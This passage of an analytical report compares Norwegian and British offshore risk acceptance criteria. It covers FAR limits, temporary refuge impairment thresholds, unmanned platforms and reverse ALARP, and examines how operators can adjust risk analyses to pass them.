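- Society as a whole gains 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million kroner, so the wall is worth building.

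Suppose the platform has a FAR of 4 without the wall and 2 with it. Under a limit of 3, the company would have to build the wall, at an expected loss of 10 million kroner. A company that sets its own limit will therefore prefer 5 or 10, while a government that counts all the losses would choose 3.

The example simplifies by treating utility as money. A company that dreads a huge loss might build the wall anyway. But a small company cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth 1 billion kroner, the wall saves it only 10 million, and its interests diverge further from society's. This may matter more than it used to, because most of today's operators in Norway arrived after 2005, when a tax scheme for exploration attracted small and medium-sized companies.

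Some of the outside losses fall on other oil companies. Vinnem thinks that if a serious blowout in the far north left oil along the coast, politicians might restrict the whole industry or even shut it down within a few years. The industry would therefore have good reason to set stricter limits on environmental risk there, but it has not done so. A company that tightened its own limit would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

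The counterargument to Abrahamsen and Aven comes from the internal control principle, on which Norway has built its offshore safety rules. Under this principle, the operator is fully responsible for identifying hazards and making sure they are controlled. The operator knows the installation better than any official, and its managers may feel less responsible if the state sets the tolerable risk, since they can then answer any criticism by pointing to the state's number. As the history of the 1-in-10,000 rule showed, many people in Norway took the principle to mean that the authorities could not set a numeric limit on risk to people.

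The internal control principle is a much better argument for letting companies decide how to meet a limit than for letting them choose the limit, because a company can be fully responsible for keeping a risk under a limit that someone else has chosen, as British employers are. Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) write in *Risikoakseptkriterier* that the Norwegian authorities still have overall responsibility for regulation and answer to society for how they interpret an acceptable standard of safety. Vinnem sees no objection in principle to limits set by the state, and notes that Norway's civil protection directorate has already published some for the hazardous sites it supervises.

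A harder objection is that the state may not choose well either. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that the authorities, like the companies, must set the limit before they know how it will affect a particular design. A strict limit might rule out an otherwise good platform. Officials who want to avoid this will also choose a fairly weak limit, so moving the decision to the state may achieve less than was argued in 2012.

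If the state set a strict limit, companies could no longer choose one they could easily meet, but they would still commission the analyses. A company that found the new limit expensive to meet would have to look for ways to lower its calculated risk through the leak frequencies and ignition probabilities. Outsiders would find this much harder to detect than a company limit that has stayed at 10 for 20 years. A regulator that tightens the limit will therefore need to examine the calculations more closely than before, though this is no reason to let companies keep setting the limit themselves.

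Aven and colleagues compare four options, one of which is for the regulator to set the level of the companies' criteria and tighten them over time. Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* describes the comparison as part of the basis for Havtil's further work on such requirements.

### Platforms without a permanent crew

The limit of 10 has seemed harmless partly because conventional platforms are far below it. New platforms without a permanent crew may not be far below it. The few unmanned wellhead platforms already in Norwegian waters have very few safety systems, and visitors arrive on a special ship and cross by a gangway. Havtil (2024) lists one of them, Oseberg H, as a simple installation that has no emergency quarters and received consent in 2020. Vinnem expects that before 2030 there will be unmanned platforms that also process oil and gas, with no living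 quarters and far fewer barriers against accidents.

On these platforms, the choice of measure can decide whether the risk meets the limit. Suppose that a platform has a FAR of 100 while people are on board, and that each visitor spends 100 hours a year there. Each visitor's yearly risk of dying on the platform is

100 × 100 / 100,000,000 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. A worker who spent 2,920 hours a year on a conventional platform with a FAR of 10 would face almost three times as much. The operator can also average the risk over all the hours that the visitor spends offshore. If the remaining 2,820 hours have a FAR of 1, the average is (100 × 100 + 2,820 × 1) / 2,920, or about 4.4.

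| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR while on the platform | 100 | 10 | fails |
| FAR over all of the visitor's hours offshore | 4.4 | 10 | passes |
| Yearly individual risk from this platform | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 (a FAR of 10 for 2,920 hours) | passes |

All three results follow from the same accident frequencies, and Section 9 does not rule out any of the three measures.

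Vinnem has studied a fictitious unmanned platform with three different levels of safety equipment, first with Budde in *Challenges for Risk on Future Autonomous Offshore Installations*. In his 2021 article, he concludes that no applicable limits exist for unmanned platforms and that those for manned platforms are unsuitable. In slides for a talk that November, he reported that process risk (the risk from oil and gas in the processing equipment), measured as individual risk, was nine times as high for an unmanned production platform. He does not name the baseline, but it is presumably a platform with more complete safety systems.

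The usual limit might not prevent even a ninefold increase. If the total FAR of an average production installation, slightly over 1, rose ninefold, it would be close to 10. Process accidents are only part of that total, so the real increase would be smaller and the platform would probably still meet the limit. This fits Vinnem's suspicion about why companies have kept such a high limit, but does not prove it.

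#### The companies' case and Vinnem's objection

According to Vinnem, the companies concentrate on societal risk, meaning the total expected harm, and seem to reason that a high risk is tolerable if it lasts only a short time. Helicopter flights, which remain one of the more dangerous parts of offshore work, are a precedent. People tolerate them because a worker flies only twice in each work period, for up to about an hour each time.

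The argument has some merit, because taking the crew off a platform can save lives even if the few people who still visit are less well protected. If ten people each spend 100 hours a year on the platform in the example, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 a year. A conventional platform with 100 people on board around the clock and a FAR of 1 has an expected 0.0088 deaths a year, almost nine times as many.

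More safety equipment could raise the risk to those visitors, because someone has to go out and maintain it. Suppose that additional fire and gas systems halve the FAR from 100 to 50, but maintaining them increases each visitor's time on board from 100 to 250 hours a year. Each visitor's yearly risk then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000. These figures are invented, and a real system might need much less maintenance, but an operator who leaves the equipment out is not necessarily trying to save money.

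Vinnem objects, as he does for main safety functions, that people working on such a platform should be equally well protected however long they stay. Risk also adds up for specialists who travel between unmanned platforms. One who spends 100 hours a year on each of 15 platforms like the one in the example has a yearly risk of 15 in 10,000, or about 1 in 670. That is above the British upper limit for workers, although the analysis for each platform gives only 1 in 10,000. The comparison with helicopters fails here because the shift pattern limits an ordinary worker's flying time, and no similar limit applies to a specialist's visits.

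Adding up each worker's risk over all the platforms would solve this second problem. The worker's employer would have to do it, or the operators together, since no single operator knows where else the worker has been. But this would not satisfy Vinnem's main demand. Someone who visits a single platform once a year could still spend those hours at a FAR of 100, and the sum would look acceptable. Vinnem wants the authorities to insist on the full requirements whenever people are on board, and he expects the companies to resist.

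The disagreement is partly about fairness, and an operator who prefers individual risk to FAR is not necessarily manipulating the analysis. There is more reason to suspect manipulation if the operator used FAR for its manned platforms and switched measures only when an unmanned design failed the FAR limit. An outsider could check this by converting one measure into the other, which requires only the hours of exposure.

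Those hours are an assumption, and they understate the risk if the equipment breaks down more often than the designers planned. But the operating record will soon show the actual hours, unlike the probability of a rare fire. On Oseberg H, workers use the ship for unplanned work as well as planned visits, and Havtil has carried out several inspections since 2020, partly to compare experience with the project's assumptions. If the log for the example platform showed 200 hours per visitor instead of 100, the yearly individual risk would be 2 in 10,000, twice the figure in the analysis.

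## The UK standard for failure of the temporary refuge

In Britain, the generally accepted limit for the impairment frequency of the temporary refuge is 1 in 1,000 a year. Operators did not choose this limit, but they decide how long the refuge must last, and that decision can determine whether a platform passes. Inspectors have also found operators who, when calculating the impairment frequency for an unmanned platform, counted a danger only for the days when people were there.

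### From Piper Alpha to a number in guidance

In July 1988 explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Many of them died from smoke in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for rescue. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended a temporary refuge on every offshore installation. According to HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*, each refuge must have a defined standard for how well it survives a major accident, including an accident that lets in smoke or toxic gas.

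*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* made refuges part of the safety case, a document in which the operator shows how it controls major hazards. The operator had to describe how it would protect people from explosion, fire, heat, smoke and fumes for as long as they might need to stay on board after an incident that was out of immediate control. The description had to cover the refuge, the routes into and out of it, the means of evacuation, and the facilities inside for monitoring the incident and organising the evacuation. This passage of the regulations sets no maximum frequency of failure.

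HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, a note for inspectors, describes 1 in 1,000 a year as the generally accepted threshold of intolerability. This number has less legal weight than the Norwegian limit of 1 in 10,000, which is in the regulations themselves. It also has less weight than the code of practice in HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016). A company on trial for breaking safety law that has not followed the code must show that it complied in some other way, or the court will find it at fault. The note has no such status, and an operator whose refuge has an impairment frequency of 1.2 in 1,000 a year has not broken the law merely by exceeding the threshold. But HSE has to accept the safety case (now jointly with a government minister for most installations), and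 the high figure gives its inspectors a reason to challenge it. No Norwegian authority has to approve a risk analysis in this way.

A refuge that meets the threshold still has to satisfy the ALARP test. If the frequency is at or near 1 in 1,000, inspectors should ask the operator to review the calculation, the definition of the refuge, its structure and how it is protected, and to make improvements where appropriate.

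HSE last updated the note in December 2020. It still refers to the 2005 safety case regulations, which new regulations replaced in 2015 for installations at sea but not for those in inland waters such as estuaries. Some related advice may have lapsed. HSE's *Fire, explosion and risk assessment* describes a 2006 information sheet on offshore risk assessment, but by July 2026 HSE's list of offshore information sheets included none from that year.

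The refuge threshold has the same value as HSE's upper limit on a worker's individual risk, but it is much stricter. Suppose that a refuge fails once in 1,000 years, half of the people on board then die, and each worker spends a third of the year offshore. A worker's yearly chance of dying in this way is

0.001 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.00017,

or about 1 in 6,000. A platform can exceed the refuge threshold while all its workers are well within the limit on individual risk, so analysts have more reason to worry about the refuge.

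The threshold is ten times the Norwegian limit for main safety functions, but the standards differ by less than that because the British figure covers every way the refuge can fail, while designers may apply the Norwegian limit to each type of load separately. In the earlier example, five loads that each met the Norwegian limit would together destroy the structure at a rate of 4.75 times in 10,000 years, almost half the British threshold.

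### How a refuge fails

The analyst lists the accidents that could send people to the refuge and estimates how often each will happen. For each one, the analyst also estimates the probability that the refuge becomes unusable before the end of its endurance time, which is how long the operator declares that it will protect people.

Smoke and gas get in because no refuge is perfectly airtight. HSE's report on smoke and gas sets out a model of how long this takes. A much simpler calculation shows the principle. If the air inside mixes evenly and the smoke outside stays equally dense, then after *t* hours

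smoke inside / smoke outside = 1 − e^(−nt),

where *n* is the number of times per hour that outside air replaces the air in the refuge. Suppose people can no longer function once the smoke inside is 20 per cent as dense as the smoke outside. With 0.35 air changes an hour, this takes 38 minutes. With 0.2, it takes 67 minutes. A refuge with an endurance time of one hour would fail in the first case and survive in the second.

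The result also depends on what counts as impairment. HSE's study of heat, *Temporary refuges on offshore installations*, explains that workers need protection from heat stress so they can still make rational decisions about the incident. By this standard, a refuge can fail well before anyone in it dies. If smoke at 20 per cent of the outside density impairs people's judgement and smoke at 50 per cent kills them, a refuge with 0.35 air changes an hour fails after 38 minutes by the first criterion and after almost two hours by the second. An analyst who counted only deaths would report a much lower impairment frequency for the same refuge.

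A refuge can also become useless while the air inside is still good. An explosion may break a wall, or a fire may weaken the structure supporting the refuge. The crew may lose the equipment for monitoring the accident, or the route to the lifeboats. In its code, HSE asks operators to set measurable, auditable standards for the refuge, including air change rate, fire resistance and concentrations of toxic substances. Operators choose the values and have to justify them.

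### Sixty minutes or thirty

The table shows the whole calculation for an imaginary platform, first with an endurance time of 60 minutes and then with 30. All the figures are invented.

| Accident | Frequency per year | Chance of impairment within 60 minutes | Impairments per year | Chance of impairment within 30 minutes | Impairments per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke or gas reaches the refuge | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 0.0009 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
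| Fire heats the refuge | 0.0015 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 0.00012 |
| Explosion hits the refuge | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Fire weakens the supports | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
| Total | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.15 | 0.00075 |

If the refuge must last 60 minutes, it fails 1.5 times in 1,000 years and exceeds the threshold. If it must last only 30 minutes, the same refuge fails 0.75 times in 1,000 years and passes. Only the explosion row stays the same, because an explosion either breaks the refuge at once or leaves it standing.

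This is harder to challenge than a convenient ignition probability, because both totals can be accurate. A second team of analysts, told to assume 30 minutes, would confirm the 0.00075 and would find the problem only if someone asked them whether 30 minutes is long enough.

To answer that, the operator has to add up the time people need to leave the platform. Suppose it takes 12 minutes for everyone to reach the refuge, 13 to count heads and search for the missing, 5 to decide to abandon the platform, and 15 to board and launch the lifeboats, for a total of 45 minutes. If the operator states an endurance time of 30 minutes, people will still need the refuge for 15 minutes after that time runs out. If the chance of impairment within 45 minutes is 0.22, the frequency of impairment is 0.0011 a year and the platform narrowly fails the standard.

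HSE's code supports this check. Protective measures must, as far as reasonably practicable, keep working in a major accident for as long as people need them. The places where people gather should stay usable long enough to bring everyone to safety in the accidents the operator has identified. The operator must also define the refuge's survival time adequately and demonstrate it, with tests where required. An operator could hardly meet all these requirements with a survival time shorter than its own evacuation takes.

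Declaring a short endurance time could also weaken the emergency plan. Under the code, the plan must deal with any reasonably foreseeable event that would make the refuge fail within the declared time. If a fire would fill the refuge with smoke after 40 minutes, an operator that has declared 60 minutes must plan for it, but one that has declared 30 minutes does not have to, even though the crew in the example would still be inside.

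An operator can have good reasons to shorten the endurance time. It may have bought lifeboats that launch faster, or found in drills that the crew can leave in 25 minutes. But an operator that shortens the time after quick drills should also lengthen it after slow ones, even if the refuge then exceeds the threshold.

### What others can measure

Several inputs to the refuge calculation are much easier to test than the probability of a rare fire. Operators must practise their emergency procedures, so there should be records of how long the crew takes to gather. Those times may be too short, because people move faster in a drill on a calm day than in smoke with injured colleagues. The code requires operators to consider how the weather and the accident would restrict an evacuation, and an inspector can ask how much time they have added to the drill results.

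Air leakage is measurable too. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on integrity testing for offshore installation temporary refuges* (2017) gives a standard method for testing it and reporting the result. If an analyst has assumed 0.2 air changes an hour and the test shows 0.35, the time until the smoke becomes too dense falls from 67 minutes to 38. HSE's information sheets from 2006 included advice on testing the fire dampers, which close the ventilation ducts and should work almost every time. They also included advice on keeping the air pressure in the refuge above the pressure outside for the whole endurance time, which helps to keep smoke out.

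These tests don't check the other half of the calculation, the accident frequency. In the example, the analyst could also get the 60-minute refuge under the threshold by lowering the frequency of all the accidents from 0.005 to 0.0033 a year. Few platforms run long enough to show which frequency is right. The inspector depends on the operator's explanation for such inputs. The code requires the operator to justify assumptions, identify which ones the result is sensitive to, and deal adequately with uncertainty.

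British operators must also record their assessment of fires, explosions and evacuation, "including each repetition of it", and keep the record in Great Britain. An inspector could compare two successive assessments to see whether the refuge improved or only the endurance time became shorter. A similar comparison is missing for Norwegian explosion analyses. But the duty applies to assessments, and HSE expects a good deal of iteration within each one. If the analyst tried an endurance time of 60 minutes and then 30, the operator might record only the second.

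### Counting only the days with people on board

HSE's most specific complaint about the impairment frequency concerns unmanned platforms. Some operators or their consultants had calculated the frequency for the full year, multiplied it by the fraction of the year when people were on board, and still given the result as "per year" in the safety case.

Suppose a refuge would fail 0.004 times a year, four times the threshold, and people visit the platform on 40 days a year. The adjusted figure is

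0.004 × 40/365 = 0.00044,

which is less than half the threshold. HSE warns that this can hide an intolerable impairment frequency. It accepts the same multiplication for individual risk, since someone who is seldom on board is less likely to be there during a fire. For the refuge, operators must use the whole year.

This is the requirement that Vinnem wants in Norway. Under the British approach, individual risk accounts for how rarely people visit, and the impairment frequency shows how well the refuge would protect them if a fire broke out while they were there. Short visits therefore lower the individual risk but not the impairment frequency, so an operator cannot use them to hide a weak refuge.

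The note is better evidence of a problem than the Norwegian examples, because HSE describes something that operators or consultants had done. HSE does not give the number of cases or accuse anyone of doing it on purpose. An analyst used to calculating individual risk might have carried the method over by mistake. Whatever the motive, the error always makes the refuge look better and can turn a failure into a pass. The note also suggests that the refuge threshold is binding for at least some unmanned platforms, even though HSE says its upper limits on individual risk rarely matter in practice.

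HSE also tells inspectors that a less cautious recalculation may be acceptable, but the operator must document, justify and explain every reduction in caution in the revised safety case. It may not "merely re-calculate" the frequency downwards with no justification. This is a sensible approach because it can be hard to tell a refined estimate from one adjusted to give a favourable result. Operators can still improve their estimates, but they have to show where the new ones came from.

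The rule works less well against an operator that justifies each change but refines its estimates only after a failure. The note does not require the operator to look as hard for assumptions that were too optimistic as for those that were too pessimistic.

### Assessments that justify a decision

HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* contrasts good assessments with the failings that HSE has encountered, and illustrates them with 26 case studies. The first pitfall listed in a summary in the *Incident Report* of JOIFF, an association of industrial fire services, is using an assessment to try to justify a decision that has already been made. The list also includes using consultants ineffectively, considering the risk from only one activity, and doing nothing with the results.

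The case studies are illustrations, so they cannot show how common any of this is, and the report covers British industry in general. This kind of assessment also does not need a numeric limit. A manager who has decided against a second fire wall may want an analysis that puts the refuge under 1 in 1,000, or one that makes the wall look too expensive. If the threshold were abolished, the manager could still want the second kind of analysis.

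### Reverse ALARP

The ALARP test is meant to make companies add protection. In "reverse ALARP", a company uses a cost-benefit calculation to justify removing protection it already has or leaving out protection that is normal elsewhere.

As an invented example, suppose a fire-resistant coating on the refuge is wearing out and would cost £3 million to replace. Without it, the refuge would fail 0.0002 more times a year. If each failure would kill half of the 50 people on board, replacing the coating would prevent 0.1 deaths over 20 years. At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £200,000, one-fifteenth of the cost. The company concludes that it need not replace the coating. The arithmetic would be the same if an engineer had proposed the coating as a new measure.

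HSE does not accept the argument. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which explains how HSE's major hazards division applies the test, states that the law rules out accepting a less protected option because it is significantly cheaper. Companies must implement every reasonably practicable option, and good practice can become more demanding as technology improves. Rushton, a specialist HSE inspector, told pipeline operators in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (2006) that cost-benefit analysis should not undermine good engineering practice. The offshore industry has also recognised the problem. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from OGUK, the trade association for British oil and gas companies, has a section called "Avoidance of Reverse ALARP". In Norway, Vinnem's consultancy Preventor reported the same practice in 2006.

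An economist might object that replacing an old coating saves the same number of lives for the same money as adding a new one. If £3 million is too much to pay for a new coating, it seems inconsistent to insist on paying it for a replacement. The money might also save more lives elsewhere.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the company is not offering to spend the £3 million on safety elsewhere, so the likely result is a more dangerous platform and a higher profit. Second, the calculation depends on a change of 0.0002 a year in how often the refuge fails, which no one can check against experience. If the true change were five times as large, the benefit would be £1 million, and the cost would be only three times the benefit. Good practice draws on what many engineers have learned from many platforms, so it makes sense to require more than one uncertain calculation before abandoning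 it.

The objection is stronger when removing equipment makes people safer, as it could on an unmanned platform by reducing maintenance visits. But the operator can then show that the total risk falls, so it does not need to argue that the money saved justifies a higher risk.

A ban on reverse ALARP is easiest to enforce when the protection already exists, because an inspector can see what the company wants to remove. On a new platform, the result depends on the company's starting design. If the first drawings include a second fire wall, the company must explain why it took the wall out, but if they don't, the wall counts as an additional measure, which the company may reject if its cost is grossly disproportionate. Good practice provides a common starting point, but an unusual platform may have few precedents, which gives the company considerable influence over what counts as normal.

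### Whether ALARP reduces the temptation

A fixed limit gives analysts a reason to adjust their assumptions mainly when a result is close to the limit. Under ALARP, they can have a reason to do so whenever a safety measure is expensive, however low the risk already is. Assumptions that lower the estimated impairment frequency also lower the estimated benefit of each improvement, so they can help a company both meet the limit and justify not making the improvement.

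For example, suppose better seals on the platform with the two endurance times would cost £2 million and prevent 40 per cent of refuge failures. As before, 50 people are on board, half of them would die if the refuge failed, the platform has 20 years left, and preventing a death is worth £2 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table does not discount future benefits.

| | 60-minute endurance time | 30-minute endurance time |
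|---|---|---|
| Refuge failures per year without the seals | 0.0015 | 0.00075 |
| Failures prevented per year | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Deaths prevented in 20 years | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Value of the deaths prevented | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 3.3 | 6.7 |

If the inspector considers a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds five times the benefit, the company has to buy the seals if the endurance time is 60 minutes, but not if it is 30. The shorter time therefore saves the company £2 million as well as getting the refuge under the threshold.

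The cost-benefit calculation requires assumptions that the threshold does not. If the company says the platform will close in 10 years instead of 20, the benefit of the seals halves while their purchase price stays the same, so the ratio is 6.7 even with an endurance time of 60 minutes. The company can also include lost production in the cost, or assume that fewer people would die. Some of these assumptions are easy to check later, such as the closing date, but by then the crew will have worked for years without the seals.

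ALARP has safeguards that a bare limit lacks. The company has to prove that a measure costs too much, and British operators must record the measures they rejected, so an inspector can see them. Because HSE has no fixed formula for gross disproportion, an analyst cannot aim for a ratio that is certain to pass. This makes small adjustments less useful, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that a company has failed the test.

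The company can also vary the uncertain assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. According to guidance posted by UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, this sensitivity analysis shows whether the assumptions are suitably cautious, and a cost-benefit analysis with more robust results is more suitable for ALARP decisions. The calculation for the seals is not robust, because changing the endurance time alone moves the ratio from 3.3 to 6.7. Under the same guidance, a cost-benefit analysis cannot be a company's only argument that a risk is ALARP, so the company would also have to compare its refuge with good practice.

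ALARP therefore seems to move some of the adjustment from the risk calculation to the cost-benefit calculation, where good practice limits how much a company can gain. Nobody has counted how often analysts adjust either calculation, so it is unclear which they adjust more.

The unmanned platforms show an advantage of a numeric limit. An inspector who found the occupancy factor could divide by it to get 0.004 a year and see at once that this was four times the threshold. If Britain relied on ALARP alone, as some Norwegians have proposed for Norway, the inspector could still correct the frequency. But the operator could reply that every available improvement was too expensive, and the inspector would have to contest the costs and benefits of each one.

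## Norway's debate over abolishing the criteria

Two of the Norwegians who proposed relying on ALARP alone were Terje Aven, a professor of risk analysis in Stavanger, and Jan Erik Vinnem, the consultant who later showed how far the limits on the fatal accident rate (FAR) exceed the predicted risk. By then, Norwegian companies had used risk analyses offshore for more than two decades and had linked them closely to acceptance criteria (Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues, 2004). In 2005 Aven and Vinnem published a paper that questioned whether such criteria were a suitable way to control risk, and by 2007 they were proposing that ALARP replace the criteria in the regulations. Aven still doubts the value of numeric limits, but Vinnem now advises the regulator to keep and tighten them.

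### The case for ALARP alone

As Vinnem sums it up, the 2007 proposal would reduce risk more for the same cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that explosions would destroy a main safety function on a platform 1.1 times in 10,000 years, just over the limit, and that reducing this to 0.9 would cost 80 million kroner. For the same money, the company could protect the platform's legs against ships and reduce the losses from collisions from 0.9 to 0.3 times in 10,000 years. The collision protection would prevent three times as many losses, but the company has to spend the money on explosions because only they exceed the limit. Abrahamsen and colleagues similarly argue that because safety budgets are limited, a company that spends money to meet a limit may cut other safety measures and end up with a more dangerous platform.

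This argument works only if the company spends the 80 million on collision protection. If it keeps the money, the platform still has both risks.

ALARP alone also fails to guarantee a minimum level of safety, as Abrahamsen and colleagues concede. A company might present a single design and reject every improvement to it as far too expensive, and the design could still be too dangerous. Britain's upper limit is meant to rule out such a design. Companies can also test only the measures that someone has proposed, and the company that would pay for a measure has little reason to propose it.

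The usual way to check whether a measure is worth its cost is a cost-benefit analysis, but Aven does not think this can settle the matter either. Aven, in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, lists a number of "myths" about risk. One is that acceptance criteria contribute to a high safety standard, and another is that a cost-benefit analysis can verify ALARP. In the 2020 review, Aven and the other authors suggest a stepwise procedure instead:

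1. If a safety measure costs little, adopt it.
2. If the uncertainties are small enough for a meaningful cost-benefit analysis, adopt the measure if the analysis favours it.
3. Otherwise, consider adopting it if it would make the platform more robust or reduce uncertainty.

In the last step, the company only has to consider the expensive measures against rare disasters, which are the ones people argue about.

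### Seven problems with numeric limits

The regulator commissioned the 2020 review to help it decide whether to give the criteria less weight, adjust them or remove them. An annex lists seven problems with using numeric limits to secure a minimum level of safety. It then discusses which would remain under qualitative criteria, such as a risk matrix with the categories high, medium and low.

| Problem with a numeric limit | Does it remain with qualitative criteria? |
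|---|---|
| The measure, such as an average FAR, describes only part of the risk | Yes |
| The result may rest on weak knowledge | Yes |
| Managers treat the comparison with the limit as the decision | Less |
| It is hard to foresee which designs a limit will rule out | Yes |
| A company that sets its own limit will choose a weak one | Yes |
| There are other ways to secure a minimum level of safety | Yes |
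| People adapt to the limit in harmful ways | No |

Abrahamsen and colleagues expect only one problem, harmful adaptation, to disappear completely, so the case for dropping the numeric criteria depends heavily on it. The quality management literature behind their claim is mainly the work of W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who opposed numeric targets in factories.

The comparison with factories is reasonable, and adjusting figures to meet a target may even be easier offshore. Anyone can check a factory's reported output by counting the parts, but nobody can observe enough explosions to check an estimate of one every 10,000 years. Still, Deming's work cannot show how often Norwegian analysts adjust their assumptions or how much this changes the results.

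Abrahamsen and colleagues do not explain why qualitative criteria would remove the problem. Presumably they mean that the company would have no number to aim for. But it would still need its preferred design to meet a criterion, and it could describe a risk as "medium" when a more cautious analyst would have called it "high".

The review's other main complaint, about "trivial" verification, is hard to reconcile with the complaint about adaptation, because verification is trivial only where a limit is easy to meet, and there nobody needs to adjust anything. Trivial verification is a good reason to abolish or tighten the FAR limits that companies set for themselves. Adaptation is mainly a danger under the state's 1-in-10,000 rule, which safety engineers also use to get stronger walls. Anyone who wants to abolish both kinds of limit has to show that the harm from adaptation exceeds the benefit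 of those walls, and the review does not try to measure either.

### Strength of knowledge

Aven's main objection to numeric limits is that a result may rest on weak knowledge, which would be a problem even if every analyst were honest. An analyst with decades of leak records and one who has to guess how a new type of platform will behave in a fire may both calculate a risk of 0.7 in 10,000, but there is much less reason to trust the second result. Risk analysts say the two results differ in strength of knowledge. The Norwegian regulator gave strength of knowledge more weight in 2015, when it revised its definition of risk to emphasise uncertainty.

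Abrahamsen and colleagues recommend different methods depending on how much is known.

| Knowledge | What the company should rely on | Use of a numeric limit |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong: familiar technology and problems | specific solutions that have worked before, with a qualitative check for surprises | specific requirements can replace it |
| Fairly strong: limited uncertainty | risk analysis, together with broader judgement | possible, but not as the only basis for a decision |
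| Weak: new technology and little experience | more research and a robust design | little help |

Numeric limits have a rather narrow role, because engineers who already know which fire wall works can require it without calculating anything, and when they know very little, the calculation is mostly guesswork.

Vinnem thinks this is too sweeping. New platforms often combine familiar components in a new way, so there may be good data on each component. Analysts can also make cautious assumptions or leave a larger margin below the limit. Companies normally test new technology before using it, which provides more data. When analysts compare two designs, many of the uncertainties affect both equally and cancel out.

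The point about components is good but limited. A valve's leak record will still be useful on a platform without a crew, but it will not show how long a small leak can continue when nobody is there to smell the gas, which may determine whether the leak causes an explosion. The point about comparing designs supports risk analysis but not a fixed limit, because an analyst can tell which of two designs is safer without knowing whether either one's risk is below 1 in 10,000. Vinnem accepts that risk analyses can be useful without limits.

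One compromise is to keep the limit but have the analyst also grade the strength of the knowledge behind the result. A company might accept a result below 1 in 10,000 only if the knowledge is at least "moderate". Abrahamsen and colleagues think this describes the risk better than a number alone, but they expect analysts would still be tempted to adapt the analysis to meet the criteria. An analyst with a result of 0.9 in 10,000 and weak knowledge would have a reason to call the knowledge moderate, and an outsider would find that grade harder to dispute than an ignition probability.

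Another proposal is to use a strict limit as a safety margin for a weaker one. If the calculated risk is below 1 in 10,000, the company can be fairly confident that the true risk is below 1 in 1,000. Abrahamsen and colleagues object that the size of the margin is difficult to justify, because the analyst usually cannot say how wrong the calculation might be.

Under their own test, a hazard is under control if its probability is low, the knowledge behind that judgement is strong, and someone has thoroughly checked that the knowledge is strong. They admit it is not obvious what counts as low, strong or thorough enough. A company could therefore argue about all three, whereas a numeric limit at least defines what counts as low.

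### Why Vinnem changed sides

In his 2021 report, a supplement to the 2020 review, Vinnem explains why he no longer supports the proposal that he and Aven made in 2007. The proposal suited an industry with a few large operators that were willing to pay extra for safety. In 2001, large, experienced companies ran every production installation in Norwegian waters. They often gave the regulator what it asked for, because a long legal dispute could delay a new field and the income from it.

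The smaller companies that arrived after 2005 paid more attention to costs. According to Vinnem, they were less willing to contribute to the industry's joint work on standards and safety improvements, and their attitude spread to the older companies, which cut back their teams of specialists. When the oil price collapsed in 2014, every company focused on cutting costs and continued to do so after the worst of the crisis. Vinnem concludes that in five to ten years the industry went from continuously improving safety to believing that existing safety is "good enough".

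Vinnem has little faith in the existing duty to keep reducing risk, and he sees no reason why it would work better without the limits. He also expects reverse ALARP to become more common if the limits are abolished. If he is right, the companies could then no longer be trusted to spend the 80 million kroner on collision protection.

His account of the industry is plausible, but he relies mostly on his own experience. He reports that the regulator warned several times after 2014 that cost-cutting had led to a large increase in serious incidents, but he gives no figures. For years the industry denied any connection. After a large fire in 2020 at the Melkøya gas plant in northern Norway, industry representatives had to admit that cuts can lead to such incidents. His figures for offshore deaths do not show a decline in safety, but major accidents are so rare that a decline over five or ten years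 might not show up in them.

Abrahamsen and colleagues are not much more optimistic about the companies. They write that the industry's interests and values differ from society's, and ask how anyone can then expect it to develop improvement processes on its own. This is a good question but awkward for them, because without a numeric limit the regulator would depend even more on these processes.

### Limits as instructions to people with other interests

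Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a government or a company's top management, must delegate work to an agent who knows more about it and has other interests. A project manager judged on cost and schedule has a reason to save money on a fire wall, and top management cannot follow every such decision. A fixed limit rules out some of these savings.

In *Propositions for using risk acceptance criteria* (2011), Jongejan, Jonkman and colleagues, including Aven, drew on Dutch flood protection, Dutch policy on major industrial hazards and the Norwegian petroleum industry. According to the 2020 review, they argued that criteria can steer agents in the direction their principals want and can prevent people from sacrificing safety to other, often short-term, interests. They also argued that criteria can save time, because an organisation does not have to evaluate every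 case from the beginning.

This is a good argument for the 1-in-10,000 rule, where the state is the principal and the companies are its agents. It is much weaker for the FAR limits, which the companies set themselves. A company's top management could use such a limit to control its project managers, but the company is still the state's agent and will not set itself a very strict limit.

Abrahamsen and colleagues accept the argument in general but think it has little relevance to Norwegian oil companies, because risk is already central to how the industry works. Vinnem's description of the newer operators is a direct answer to this point. Abrahamsen and colleagues' worry that weak limits make companies less attentive to risk is reasonable, but a stricter limit would solve that problem just as well as having no limit.

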